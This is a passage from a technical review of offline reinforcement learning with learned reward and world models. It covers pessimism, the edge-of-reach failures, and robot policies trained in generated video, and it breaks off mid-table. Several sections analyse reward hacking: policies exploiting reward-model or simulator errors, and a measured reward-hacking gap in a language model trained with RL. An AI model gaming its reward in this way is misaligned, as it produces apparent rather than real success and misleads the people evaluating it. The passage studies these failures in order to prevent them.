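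The factor $C_R$ disappears because the second proof measures the reward error inside the world model, along the policy that would be best in that model under the true reward. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, that policy is one of the candidates, so the preference questions are about behaviour like its own. Recorded pairs may not include such behaviour, and $C_R$ can be very large because it depends on whole trajectories.

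However, one step of the proof seems to need a further condition. The statistical guarantee limits the average error of each plausible reward function separately, but the proof uses it to limit the average of $u$, which is computed from the worst functions for each pair separately. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common comparisons and, for each one, a reward function that gets only that comparison wrong, by 0.5. Each function has an average error of 0.0005, but the average of $u$ is at least 0.5. So something like a coverage factor may return when the reward models are very flexible.

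More answers shrink only the reward term. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the transition error and $\varepsilon$ the target. The number of preferences needed then grows as

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}.$$

With a target of 0.20, raising the transition error from 0.05 to 0.15 reduces the allowable reward error from 0.15 to 0.05, which multiplies the number of preferences needed by nine. At a transition error of 0.20, no number of preferences can guarantee the target. The transition error sets a minimum for the bound, but an agent can sometimes do better than that minimum. Pace and colleagues construct a case where it does, because the reward and transition errors offset each other.

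### How many questions the method saves

Pace and colleagues counted how many answers it took to get within 20 points of the optimal policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over six runs. The last column is for an online method that collected preferences on rollouts in the real environment and also used those rollouts to improve its world model.

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Imagined pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Real rollouts |
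|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed the fewest answers of the three offline methods on every task. Compared with asking about the most uncertain recorded pairs, it needed 23% to 30% fewer answers on the three middle tasks, and the reduction was much larger on the other two. The Star MDP, a small artificial problem, suits the method especially well. Every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state, so comparing two of them reveals little about how bad it is. An imagined trajectory can avoid that state, which makes a single comparison informative.

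The sepsis task is harder, with 1,440 patient states, three treatments that can each be on or off, and a reward only for survival or death. Sim-OPRL needed three times as many answers on this task as the online method, which could keep improving its world model. In all five tasks, a program with access to the true reward function gave the answers, so the experiments don't show how well doctors would judge simulated patients.

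Pace and colleagues also tested the method on the Star MDP with parts removed. Returns fell when the final policy simply maximised the estimated value, because the data don't show how to reach one of the states. This test removed the reward and dynamics penalties together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Returns also fell when pessimism about the dynamics was removed from only the imagined rollouts, and when the questions compared any two candidates instead of the most uncertain pair.

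### Transition data or preference labels?

Better transition data reduce the number of answers needed, as the theorem predicts. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Sim-OPRL needed 50 answers when the recorded behaviour was random, 36 when it was mediocre, and 30 when it was a mixture of mediocre and expert. With a fixed budget of 30 answers, it scored 49, 69 and 80 respectively. On the random data, its score at that budget was only slightly higher than the 47 achieved by asking about the most uncertain recorded pairs.

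More expert data can make learning from preferences harder. On the Star MDP, a dataset of purely optimal behaviour had this effect because the trajectories were all alike.

The bound also implies a cheapest way to divide a budget. Write the transition term as $a/\sqrt{N_T}$ and the reward term as $b/\sqrt{N_R}$, and suppose that one answer costs $c$ times as much as one transition. For a given total error, the cost is lowest when

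$$\frac{\text{transition error}}{\text{reward error}}=\left(\frac{a^2}{c\,b^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If $a=b$ and an answer costs 1,000 times as much as a transition, the transition error should be a tenth of the reward error. For a target of 0.20, that means a transition error of about 0.018 and a reward error of about 0.182. Allowing 0.10 for each would cost three times as much. Longer episodes and poorer coverage raise $a$, so the best split then allows more transition error.

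Collecting data for the world model can take people longer than giving feedback. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applied ReQueST to a task where an agent collects apples without falling off a ledge. People spent 160 hours exploring the environment to produce data for the world model, and 10 hours labelling 700 clips that the world model generated. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how good the situation was at every moment. The agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 curves, while the world model kept improving with more data.

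The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. These labels came from real people, unlike those in the Sim-OPRL experiments. Rahtz and colleagues stress that people need high-quality simulated video to give meaningful feedback. Their agent had no uncertainty penalty, but it chose among only 128 random action sequences at a time, which may have limited how far it could exploit errors in either model.

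### Letting the reward model answer

If people's time is short, the learned reward model can label imagined trajectories instead. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains three reward models on 100 human or scripted preferences, then uses them to label pairs of imagined trajectories. It keeps a pair only if the average predicted probability for the preferred trajectory exceeds a threshold, set between 0.75 and 0.99, and the standard deviation across the three models is below 0.05 or 0.08. The reward models then train again on both the original and the new labels.

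This rule is the reverse of Sim-OPRL's. Sim-OPRL looks for comparisons on which the reward models disagree, because a person can settle them. In LEASE the reward models supply the labels themselves and have no new information to settle a disagreement, so it keeps the comparisons on which they already agree. Liu and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error therefore includes a term for wrong labels, which more imagined data cannot remove. If all three models confidently make the same mistake, the wrong label passes both tests and training reinforces the mistake.

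LEASE uses the world model only to produce trajectories for the reward models. The policy learns from recorded transitions with a standard offline algorithm, either CQL or IQL. The table gives average scores over six datasets of simulated walking and running robots.

| Training data for the reward model | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 labels | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| 100 labels | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| 100 labels and unfiltered imagined pairs | 59.4 | 63.7 |
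| 100 labels and filtered imagined pairs (LEASE) | 64.4 | 66.7 |

The imagined pairs improved the results only when filtered. With the filter, LEASE matched the results from 2,000 labels under CQL but closed only a small part of the gap under IQL. More than two thirds of the gain under CQL came from one dataset, where scores varied widely between runs. Cutting the labels from 100 to 20 lowered LEASE's average under CQL only from 64.4 to 63.6, so these tasks may not depend much on an accurate reward.

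A poor world model can do harm even though the policy never trains on imagined states. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, Liu and colleagues trained the world model for fewer steps to make it less accurate. As its error rose from 1.05 to 1.42 and then 2.36, the score fell from 132.5 to 126.4 and then 87.7, though the last score varied widely between runs. Using the 100 labels alone gave 128.1, so the agent would have done better without imagined data than with either of the two worse world models.

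### Judging a trajectory that could not happen

People who label simulated behaviour will sometimes see impossible things, and what the reward model learns from their answers depends on what is impossible. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, answers about impossible moves were essential. The agent started in one corner during training but near a trap in the opposite corner during testing, and ordinary behaviour in training almost never reached the trap. Their method, ReQueST, generated questions about single steps that jumped from the start to anywhere on the map, far beyond the agent's top speed. The reward model learned from the answers to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models were trained only on questions about real behaviour failed 75% of the time.

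The jump was impossible, but it ended at an ordinary position on the map, and the label concerned only that position. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that unrealistic questions would help. In a car-racing game, however, questions that strictly followed the world model worked best. The researchers suggest that strange images are hard to interpret, although the labels came from a program rather than from people.

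A truthful answer can also push the agent towards an impossible plan. Pace and colleagues' gridworld contains a square worth 20 points behind a barrier the agent cannot cross, and a square worth 10 that it can reach. Suppose a faulty simulator lets the agent through the barrier. A person who compares a trajectory ending on each square will rightly prefer the one that ends on 20, and the reward model will learn the correct values. The agent then becomes more confident in a plan that will fail. Since all the error is now in the dynamics term, only caution about the dynamics can stop the agent from choosing that plan.

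The third case is a state that cannot exist, such as a hand halfway through a cup. If people give such states the lowest reward, 0, the states' contribution to the value error, $d'r'$, is also 0. The simulator still spends too little time in real states, which tends to make the value estimate too low. Telling people to give impossible states a reward of 0 would therefore be a form of pessimism, though it only works for errors they notice.

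### Asking what is realistic

Answers about realism can also correct the world model directly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask which of two imagined trajectories is more physically plausible, rather than which does the task better. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the total reward with the trajectory's log-likelihood under the world model, $\sum\log\hat T(s'\mid s,a)$.

Suppose the world model gives probability 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to being stopped by it. For these two single steps, the formula predicts that a person will find being stopped more realistic with probability $0.3/(0.3+0.6)$, or one third. When the person chooses being stopped, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

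Learning dynamics from scratch this way takes many answers, because each one carries little information about the full next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that it took about a million answers to match what the world model learned from 1,000 real transitions. Their method, RENEW, therefore starts from an existing world model and asks mainly about states where an ensemble's predictions disagree.

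With 1,600 answers on 10 by 10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while questions about random states raised it to 93.2%. On 20 by 20 mazes the advantage was smaller, 94.9% against 93.2%. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, 100,000 answers about random states made the world model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. But on two continuous control tasks, random questions did better than RENEW under the setting that worked best for both methods.

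If such repairs lower the transition error, they also reduce the number of task preferences needed. With a target of 0.20, cutting the transition error from 0.15 to 0.10 reduces the number of preferences in Pace and colleagues' formula by a factor of four. It is unknown whether RENEW's repairs would reduce it that much. In the experiments, a program that knew the true transitions answered every query by choosing the prediction closer to the truth. People may notice a simulated agent walking through a wall but miss a slightly wrong friction coefficient. The experiments also measured prediction accuracy and ensemble disagreement, not the returns of policies trained in the repaired models, and a more accurate world model can still rank policies badly.

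## When caution about one model covers for the other, and when caution backfires

Researchers usually judge a cautious method by the real score of the policy it produces. They can tell from a high score that the method worked, but not which error the caution removed. A penalty for unfamiliar dynamics may also protect against a wrong reward, because it keeps the policy close to behaviour that people chose to record. A penalty may even fix a fault in the training algorithm that has little to do with the reward model or the world model.

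### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on wrong rewards, replacing every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They ran five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, including tuning runs.

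The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm that trains its policy against an adversary. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data from a policy's training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour.

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
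| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the true one. The negated reward punishes the hopper for staying upright and moving forward, yet the policy trained on it stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000. The recorded episodes averaged 457 steps.

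### Why staying near the data can be enough

A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything the data don't cover. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the data contain many upright states and nothing after a fall. If the negated reward is −1 for each upright step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100. But the learner has no evidence about what follows a fall, and ATAC's value estimates can go as low as −200 in this case. The learner therefore keeps the hopper upright, even though the reward penalizes every upright step. In this dataset a trajectory's true score is almost proportional to its length, so avoiding falls is nearly the same as scoring well.

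Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J_{r'}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to never leaving the data,}$$

where $r'$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong. They call the data *positively biased* if every policy that nearly solves this problem is also close to optimal under the true reward. The learned policy is then close to optimal if three conditions hold:

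- The learner is pessimistic enough.
- The data cover the best policy.
- The data are positively biased for the wrong rewards in question.

If the data come only from an optimal policy, the third condition holds for any reward, because the only way to stay inside the data is to behave optimally. But the recorded behaviour doesn't have to be good. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent on a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped early if the agent touched lava and otherwise at a time limit, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm found the key with all three wrong rewards, because the key was the only place where it could avoid running out of data. An agent that imitated the same data failed.

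The same tendency can keep an agent safe. Li and colleagues deleted every recorded transition that broke a safety rule from the data for 16 simulated navigation tasks, then trained ordinary offline learners on the rest. One of these learners, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on about half the tasks, roughly as often as the best specialised methods.

In an agent with two learned models, a strong dynamics penalty could leave the policy so few alternatives that the reward model's errors would have little effect on its choice. Li and colleagues' proofs cover the world-model methods MOPO and MOReL, but their experiments used only algorithms without a world model, so the experiments tested wrong rewards but not wrong dynamics.

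### Where the protection fails

The protection weakens when the data contain several ways to survive. The hopper's replay data come from many different policies, and the negated reward cut ATAC's score there from 101.5 to 48.1. The cheetah cannot fall, so all its episodes last 1,000 steps and their length doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. On the medium-expert mixture, every wrong reward led to a worse policy than imitation.

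More varied data raise the score of the best policy that an offline learner can find with the right reward, but they also increase the harm that a wrong reward can cause. An engineer who doubts the reward model may therefore do better with a narrow set of good demonstrations than by collecting data that are as varied as possible, as researchers often advise.

If the recorded behaviour is biased against what the user wants, pessimism keeps the agent close to that behaviour, and even the right reward may not correct the bias. Li and colleagues warn that offline learners can preserve social biases in this way, and that relabelling the data with new rewards won't easily remove them.

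The learner may also not be pessimistic enough. CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on the medium walker data with the true reward, but only 2.0 with the zero reward, 1.2 with the random reward and 14.5 with the negated reward.

Two choices in the experiments helped the wrong rewards score well. First, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the hopper or walker fell. With those transitions, the learner would be trained on data showing that a fall ends the episode, and under the negated reward a quick end is better than a long run of losses. This removal did not by itself cause the high scores, since ATAC scored 88.1 on the medium hopper data with the true reward and no falls. Second, they used true scores to choose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, which an engineer who has only a wrong reward cannot do.

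### What a benchmark score reveals about the reward model

On a dataset like the medium hopper data, a policy can score above 90 with a useless reward model. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found the same problem in D4RL. Many algorithms did surprisingly well when every reward was set to zero or to the dataset's average, and they needed no reward information on datasets of pure expert behaviour. But scores fell significantly in a maze where the agent travels to randomly chosen goals. These findings may help explain why LEASE lost so little with far fewer preference labels.

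Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They estimate a dataset's positive bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable score and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true score that any of the three wrong rewards produces. If $J^*$ is 100, ATAC's results give a bias of about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the cheetah mixture. The cheetah data are much better for comparing reward models, because a bad reward there costs up to 59 points instead of 8.5.

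The bias can depend on how researchers record the data, even within one benchmark. In Meta-World, episodes normally last 500 steps whether or not the robot succeeds. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that success ended the episode with a marker that the goal was complete. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC then succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for imitation. Li and colleagues note that data without such markers generally lack the positive bias.

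The same problem affects ablations of an agent with two penalties. Removing the reward penalty may not hurt performance on positively biased data, because the dynamics penalty already keeps the policy near good behaviour. That result would not show that the reward penalty is unnecessary on broader data.

These results support pessimism as a method, because caution made the learners robust. They also do not affect the guarantees for pessimism with a correct reward. They undermine only the inference that a good score implies a good reward model.

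### When perfect models make penalties fail

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested MOBILE, a leading method that penalises disagreement within an ensemble of world models. When they replaced the learned models with the true transitions and rewards and changed nothing else, MOBILE's average score over nine D4RL datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5.

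The score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on the medium hopper data and from 115.2 to 7.7 on the walker's medium-expert data. On the cheetah's replay data it stayed at about 72. With a perfect model, there is no disagreement to penalize, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods all become zero. These methods then reduce to the same algorithm, so the failure applies to all of them.

The cause is the length of the imagined rollouts. To stop errors from accumulating, these methods usually start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps. They then train a value function with the update

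$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy takes there. The last state of a rollout appears only on the right-hand side. If no policy can reach that state earlier in a rollout, training uses its value but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach* states.

An error in the value of such a state spreads backwards. A state $k$ steps earlier inherits $\gamma^k$ of it, or 95% for $k=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The policy then moves toward states whose values are too high, so training uses those values more often. When Sims and colleagues trained without a penalty in a learned model, the estimated values exceeded $10^{10}$. Reward errors alone could explain such values only if predicted rewards were around 100 million per step, but they stayed below 10 and were close to the true rewards.

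They confirmed the explanation in a simple task where a point moves around a plane. Even with perfect dynamics, training failed when rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Correcting the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

Dynamics penalties may help because edge-of-reach states also tend to lie far from the data, where world models disagree. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and disagreement among value functions was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. Sims and colleagues therefore propose RAVL, which drops the dynamics penalty, trains an ensemble of value functions and uses their lowest estimate of the next state's value. RAVL averaged 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with perfect ones on the same nine datasets.

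RAVL is still pessimistic, since it takes the lowest of several value estimates. Its success shows that caution about values can replace caution about dynamics on these benchmarks, where the learned dynamics are highly accurate, as Sims and colleagues acknowledge. On harder tasks with camera images, they also kept a dynamics penalty because it improved the results.

MOPO's theorem also still holds, because it concerns the policy that maximises the penalised value in the world model, and an algorithm whose value estimates explode does not find that policy. But a good benchmark score is weaker evidence than it seemed that a penalty works by countering model error. A penalty coefficient tuned with short rollouts may partly compensate for edge-of-reach states, so the best coefficient could change with longer rollouts or a better world model.

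### Averaging over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, do without the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks, each of which predicts both the reward and the next state. It treats them as equally plausible and looks for the policy with the highest average value:

$$\max_\pi\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}J_{m_i}(\pi),$$

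where $m_i$ is the $i$-th network. Each imagined rollout uses one randomly chosen network from start to finish. The policy bases its actions on everything it has seen so far in the episode, including the rewards. It can therefore learn to recognise which network best matches its surroundings and act accordingly.

A task with two options shows the advantage of adapting. Suppose the data contain only option A, which gives an average reward of 0.5, while B might average 0.2 or 0.8. Over 100 rounds, a heavily penalised agent always picks A and earns 50. An adaptive agent can try B ten times and then keep the better option. Ignoring the small chance of misjudging B, it earns 80 if B is good and 47 if B is bad. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment, where adaptive agents lost a little when the unseen option was worse and gained much more when it was better.

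NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses long rollouts to limit overestimated values. After 500 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, only 0.7% of an error in the last state's value reaches the first state. A rollout continues until the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, which often takes hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff for stopping to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

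The table compares average scores with those of the best cautious method that uses a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit object manipulation | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderately broad coverage. Pessimism did better on narrow data, where NEUBAY was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets. On the medium hopper data, NEUBAY scored 54.2, about half the best score from a cautious method, 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8.

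However, the penalty did not help everywhere. On the four AntMaze tasks that NEUBAY solved at least some of the time, even the weakest penalty that Ni and colleagues tried cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, a mild penalty left the average almost unchanged, and the strongest reduced it to 57.4.

A defender of pessimism could object that NEUBAY is cautious too, because it stops rollouts where the networks disagree. MOReL draws a similar boundary but also gives the agent a low reward for crossing it. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, a common practice that a truly offline learner can't follow. They also recommend bringing penalties back where safety matters. Trying an unfamiliar option ten times does little harm in a game, but in a hospital each trial could harm a patient.

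Learning during an episode works less well when the reward model comes from preferences. The agent sees which states follow its actions, so it can correct its beliefs about the dynamics. But it never sees the true reward, and a score from its own reward model would only repeat that model's errors. So it is left with an average over reward models, and in the language-model experiments described earlier, the average of an ensemble gave less protection than the lowest score.

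In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, the risky action's true value is 0.45, but its average value over the four hypotheses is 0.556 with the weights used for Cohen and Hutter's agent. If the safe action is worth 0.5, an agent that averages picks the risky one and loses 0.05. Cohen and Hutter's agent would value the risky action at 0.45 and choose the safe one. If the weights are right, averaging should do better over many such decisions, and pessimism mainly protects against wrong weights.

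Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, NEUBAY can in principle account for reward and dynamics errors that occur together, because each network predicts both. In the example, the average falls from 0.556 to 0.52 if the two unlikely values have a common cause.

### Caution before further training

Pessimism may also have side effects if training continues after the cautious stage. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pessimism's Paradox* with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model. They first trained it offline on AI-generated preference labels using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. They used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for the coefficient $\beta$, which controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point.

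They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models (the learned score). The true score was the share of correct final answers. To measure reward hacking, they divided each score by its starting value, subtracted the true result from the learned one, and added up the positive gaps over training.

| Offline caution ($\beta$) | Accumulated gap | Average disagreement among reward models |
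|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

By this measure, the most cautious offline training led to almost five times as much reward hacking as the least cautious. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied, so that they fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and online training then exploits that disagreement.

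The paper's other measurements give this explanation little support. The entropy of the model's word choices, which measures their variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three values of $\beta$. The proposed mechanism requires entropy to fall as $\beta$ rises, but a derivation in the appendix implies that it should rise. The most cautious model's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were. Only the increase in disagreement fits the explanation, and disagreement rose by just 16% while the accumulated gap more than quadrupled.

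The measure of hacking is also sensitive to the starting scores. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning the normalised true score was above the normalised learned score. With the lowest $\beta$, it reached about −3 million. A gap this large can occur when a starting score is almost zero, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant. For example, a model that answered none of the first problems correctly and 36% later on would have a normalised true score of about 3 million. The gaps are hard to compare across the three models because their starting scores differ so much.

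Sahoo and colleagues also report only one result for each value of $\beta$. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering alone is weak evidence. The models differed in more than the offline stage, because $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty during online training. Sahoo and colleagues call for testing more values of $\beta$, more tasks and other model families.

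Even if the effect is real, it would not contradict the theory of pessimism. The theory's guarantees apply to a policy that maximises a cautious estimate, but the online stage maximised an ordinary average and ignored the disagreement among the reward models. A follow-up experiment could subtract that disagreement during online training and test whether the effect persists. The practical warning is still reasonable, since caution in one stage of training guarantees nothing about a later stage without it.

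### Which errors the experiments tested

The four sets of experiments differ in which models were wrong.

| Experiments | Reward | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Deliberately wrong | Recorded transitions, no world model |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Learned from preferences | Known exactly |
| Sims and colleagues, main test | Exact | Exact |
| Ni and colleagues | Learned from recorded rewards | Learned |

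Sims and colleagues also made the model gradually worse on one walker dataset by blending its predictions with those of a random model. This changed the predicted rewards and next states together, so it can't show how much each error mattered. Ni and colleagues had errors in both reward and next-state predictions, but did not vary one while holding the other fixed. No experiment in the table trained a policy on a preference-based reward model inside a learned world model.

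Pace and colleagues, and Wang and Zhou, used both a reward model and a world model, but their ablations don't show which kind of caution mattered. Researchers could separate the two errors by training policies with all four combinations of true or learned rewards and true or learned dynamics, with and without each penalty. The cheetah mixture would suit this test because a policy can't score well there just by staying near the data. Every run would also need long rollouts or cautious value estimates so that edge-of-reach states don't distort the comparison.

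## Robot policies trained inside learned video simulators

Robotics researchers train policies with learned reward models inside learned simulators, although the reward models usually learn from frames labelled as successes rather than from preferences. The policies are *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build them by training a vision-language model further on recorded robot trajectories. The simulator, or world model, is a video generator that takes the latest camera frames and a planned movement and generates the frames the camera would record next.

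Training usually goes through five steps:

1. Engineers train the policy to imitate demonstrations, sometimes only one per task.
2. They run this policy on the robot and train the video generator on the recordings.
3. They train a classifier to recognise success in a camera frame.
4. The policy practises in generated video. It picks a short series of movements, the generator produces the resulting frames, and the policy picks its next movements from those. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if the classifier detects success.
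5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and practice continues.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It runs several rollouts from the same starting point and makes the movements in those with above-average rewards for the group more likely. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail and one appears to succeed. The average reward is 1/8, so the apparent success is 7/8 above it and each failure is 1/8 below. The apparent success therefore has seven times as much weight as any single failure, and if it is false, it can dominate the update.

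### Three kinds of false success

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the basic problem with a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails when the real robot performs the same task. The classifier is right to label the video a success, because it does show the robot picking up the object. The error is entirely in the simulator, so more success labels would not help.

A classifier can also misjudge an accurate picture. For example, the gripper may hide that a block is beside the box, not in it. Optimisation tends to exploit such errors. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained video generators to score well with standard video judges and found four kinds of undeserved reward. Some videos hid physical defects behind blur, shadows or other objects, some contained hardly any motion, some simplified the background, and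 some broke physical laws while superficially matching the instruction.

In the third case, both models are wrong. The generator might show a cube fused with the gripper, and the classifier, which was not trained on such images, might label it a success.

Suppose a policy grasps a cube securely in 30% of real attempts and drops it in the rest. The simulator's videos show a secure grasp in 45% of attempts, a drop in 40% and a fused cube in 15%. The classifier labels all secure grasps, 10% of drops and 80% of fused cubes as successes. The measured success rate is then 45% + 4% + 12% = 61%, which is 31 points too high. The simulator's error alone would add 15 points and the classifier's alone would add 7. The remaining 9 points are the interaction term.

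The way these systems detect success adds to the risk. The later system WoVR+ counts a rollout as a success as soon as the classifier detects success in any frame. If a classifier wrongly detected success in one frame in 1,000, independently each time, 23% of failed 256-frame rollouts would contain at least one false success. Errors on neighbouring frames are usually related, so the true figure would be lower, but a classifier that is accurate on individual frames can still be unreliable over a whole rollout.

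### Starting closer to the critical moment

*WMPO* (2025) trains its policy entirely inside a learned video world model. Jiang and colleagues object that WMPO treats this model as a drop-in replacement for a simulator, so the policy can exploit the model's errors. These errors accumulate because the model continues from its own earlier output. Jiang and colleagues' method, WoVR, generates eight frames at a time, so a 512-frame rollout takes 64 rounds. Its average error, on a standard measure of how different two images look, was 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512.

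WoVR reduces the damage in three ways. It makes the generator more stable, partly by always including the first real frame in its input. It also starts some rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the policy typically fails, which shortens the stretch of video the generator has to produce. Once the policy has changed, engineers run it on the robot again and train the generator on the new recordings.

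The main tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in which a conventional physics simulator stands in for the real world. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, also using 2,500 recorded trajectories per suite, reached 50.9%, and reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO reached 44.6%. On the suite with the longest tasks, WMPO stayed at the initial 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. A policy trained on all the demonstrations had less room to improve. WoVR raised its success from 88.1% to 96.0%, and WMPO raised it to 92.4%.

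Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on two suites, Spatial and Object:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50.0% |
| WMPO | 66.6% |
| WoVR, 1,500 trajectories from the initial policy | 75.8% |
| WoVR, 2,500 trajectories from the initial policy | 77.5% |
| WoVR with the refreshed generator, but no starts near failures | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

With equal amounts of data, refreshing the generator added 5.0 points and starting near failures added 2.8. Even without the refresh, WoVR beat WMPO by 10.9 points, so much of its advantage probably comes from its better video generator.

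The training curves show why the refresh helped. Before the refresh, success in generated video kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged, which is the usual sign of model exploitation. Afterwards, the two curves agreed more closely. However, a refresh requires running the new policy on the robot, so an offline learner cannot use it. A refresh also corrects the simulator's errors with new data instead of making the agent cautious about them.

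On a real Franka arm, WoVR also raised average success over three tasks with 30 trials each from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it raised success from 15.5% to 28.9%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how much worse the resulting policy may be than the best one.

Short rollouts caused the edge-of-reach failures that Sims and colleagues found, but these failures do not arise in WoVR because it uses GRPO, which has no value function. However, a short rollout produces a useful reward only if the policy can succeed before the rollout ends. This may explain why longer imagined rollouts gave better policies, within the tested range, in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026).

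### WoVR+ and tasks with several stages

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to robots with several cameras. Its generator predicts the views from the robot's head and both wrists together. It receives the planned movement as a drawing of the gripper's position in each view, which ties the generated pictures more closely to the actions.

WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. The policy plans a chunk of several movements at once, and training adds random noise so that it tries new things. Independent noise on each movement makes the arm jitter, which the generator predicts poorly. WoVR+ adds the same noise to every movement in a chunk, so the arm's path changes smoothly. On a simulated bottle-adjusting task, this led to 91.8% success from random starting positions after 50 updates, compared with 74.2% for independent noise. This works somewhat like pessimism,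 because it keeps practice within the range that the simulator can predict.

If a policy completes each stage of a four-stage task 70% of the time, only 34% of its rollouts reach the last stage, and all the video up to that point is generated. Zhou and colleagues found that such rollouts increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. For long tasks, WoVR+ therefore starts rollouts from recorded frames at the beginning of each stage and uses a separate classifier to detect whether the policy completes that stage.

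They tested this on a real robot that packs a phone into a box, with 20 trials per version:

| Training in generated video | Completed tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
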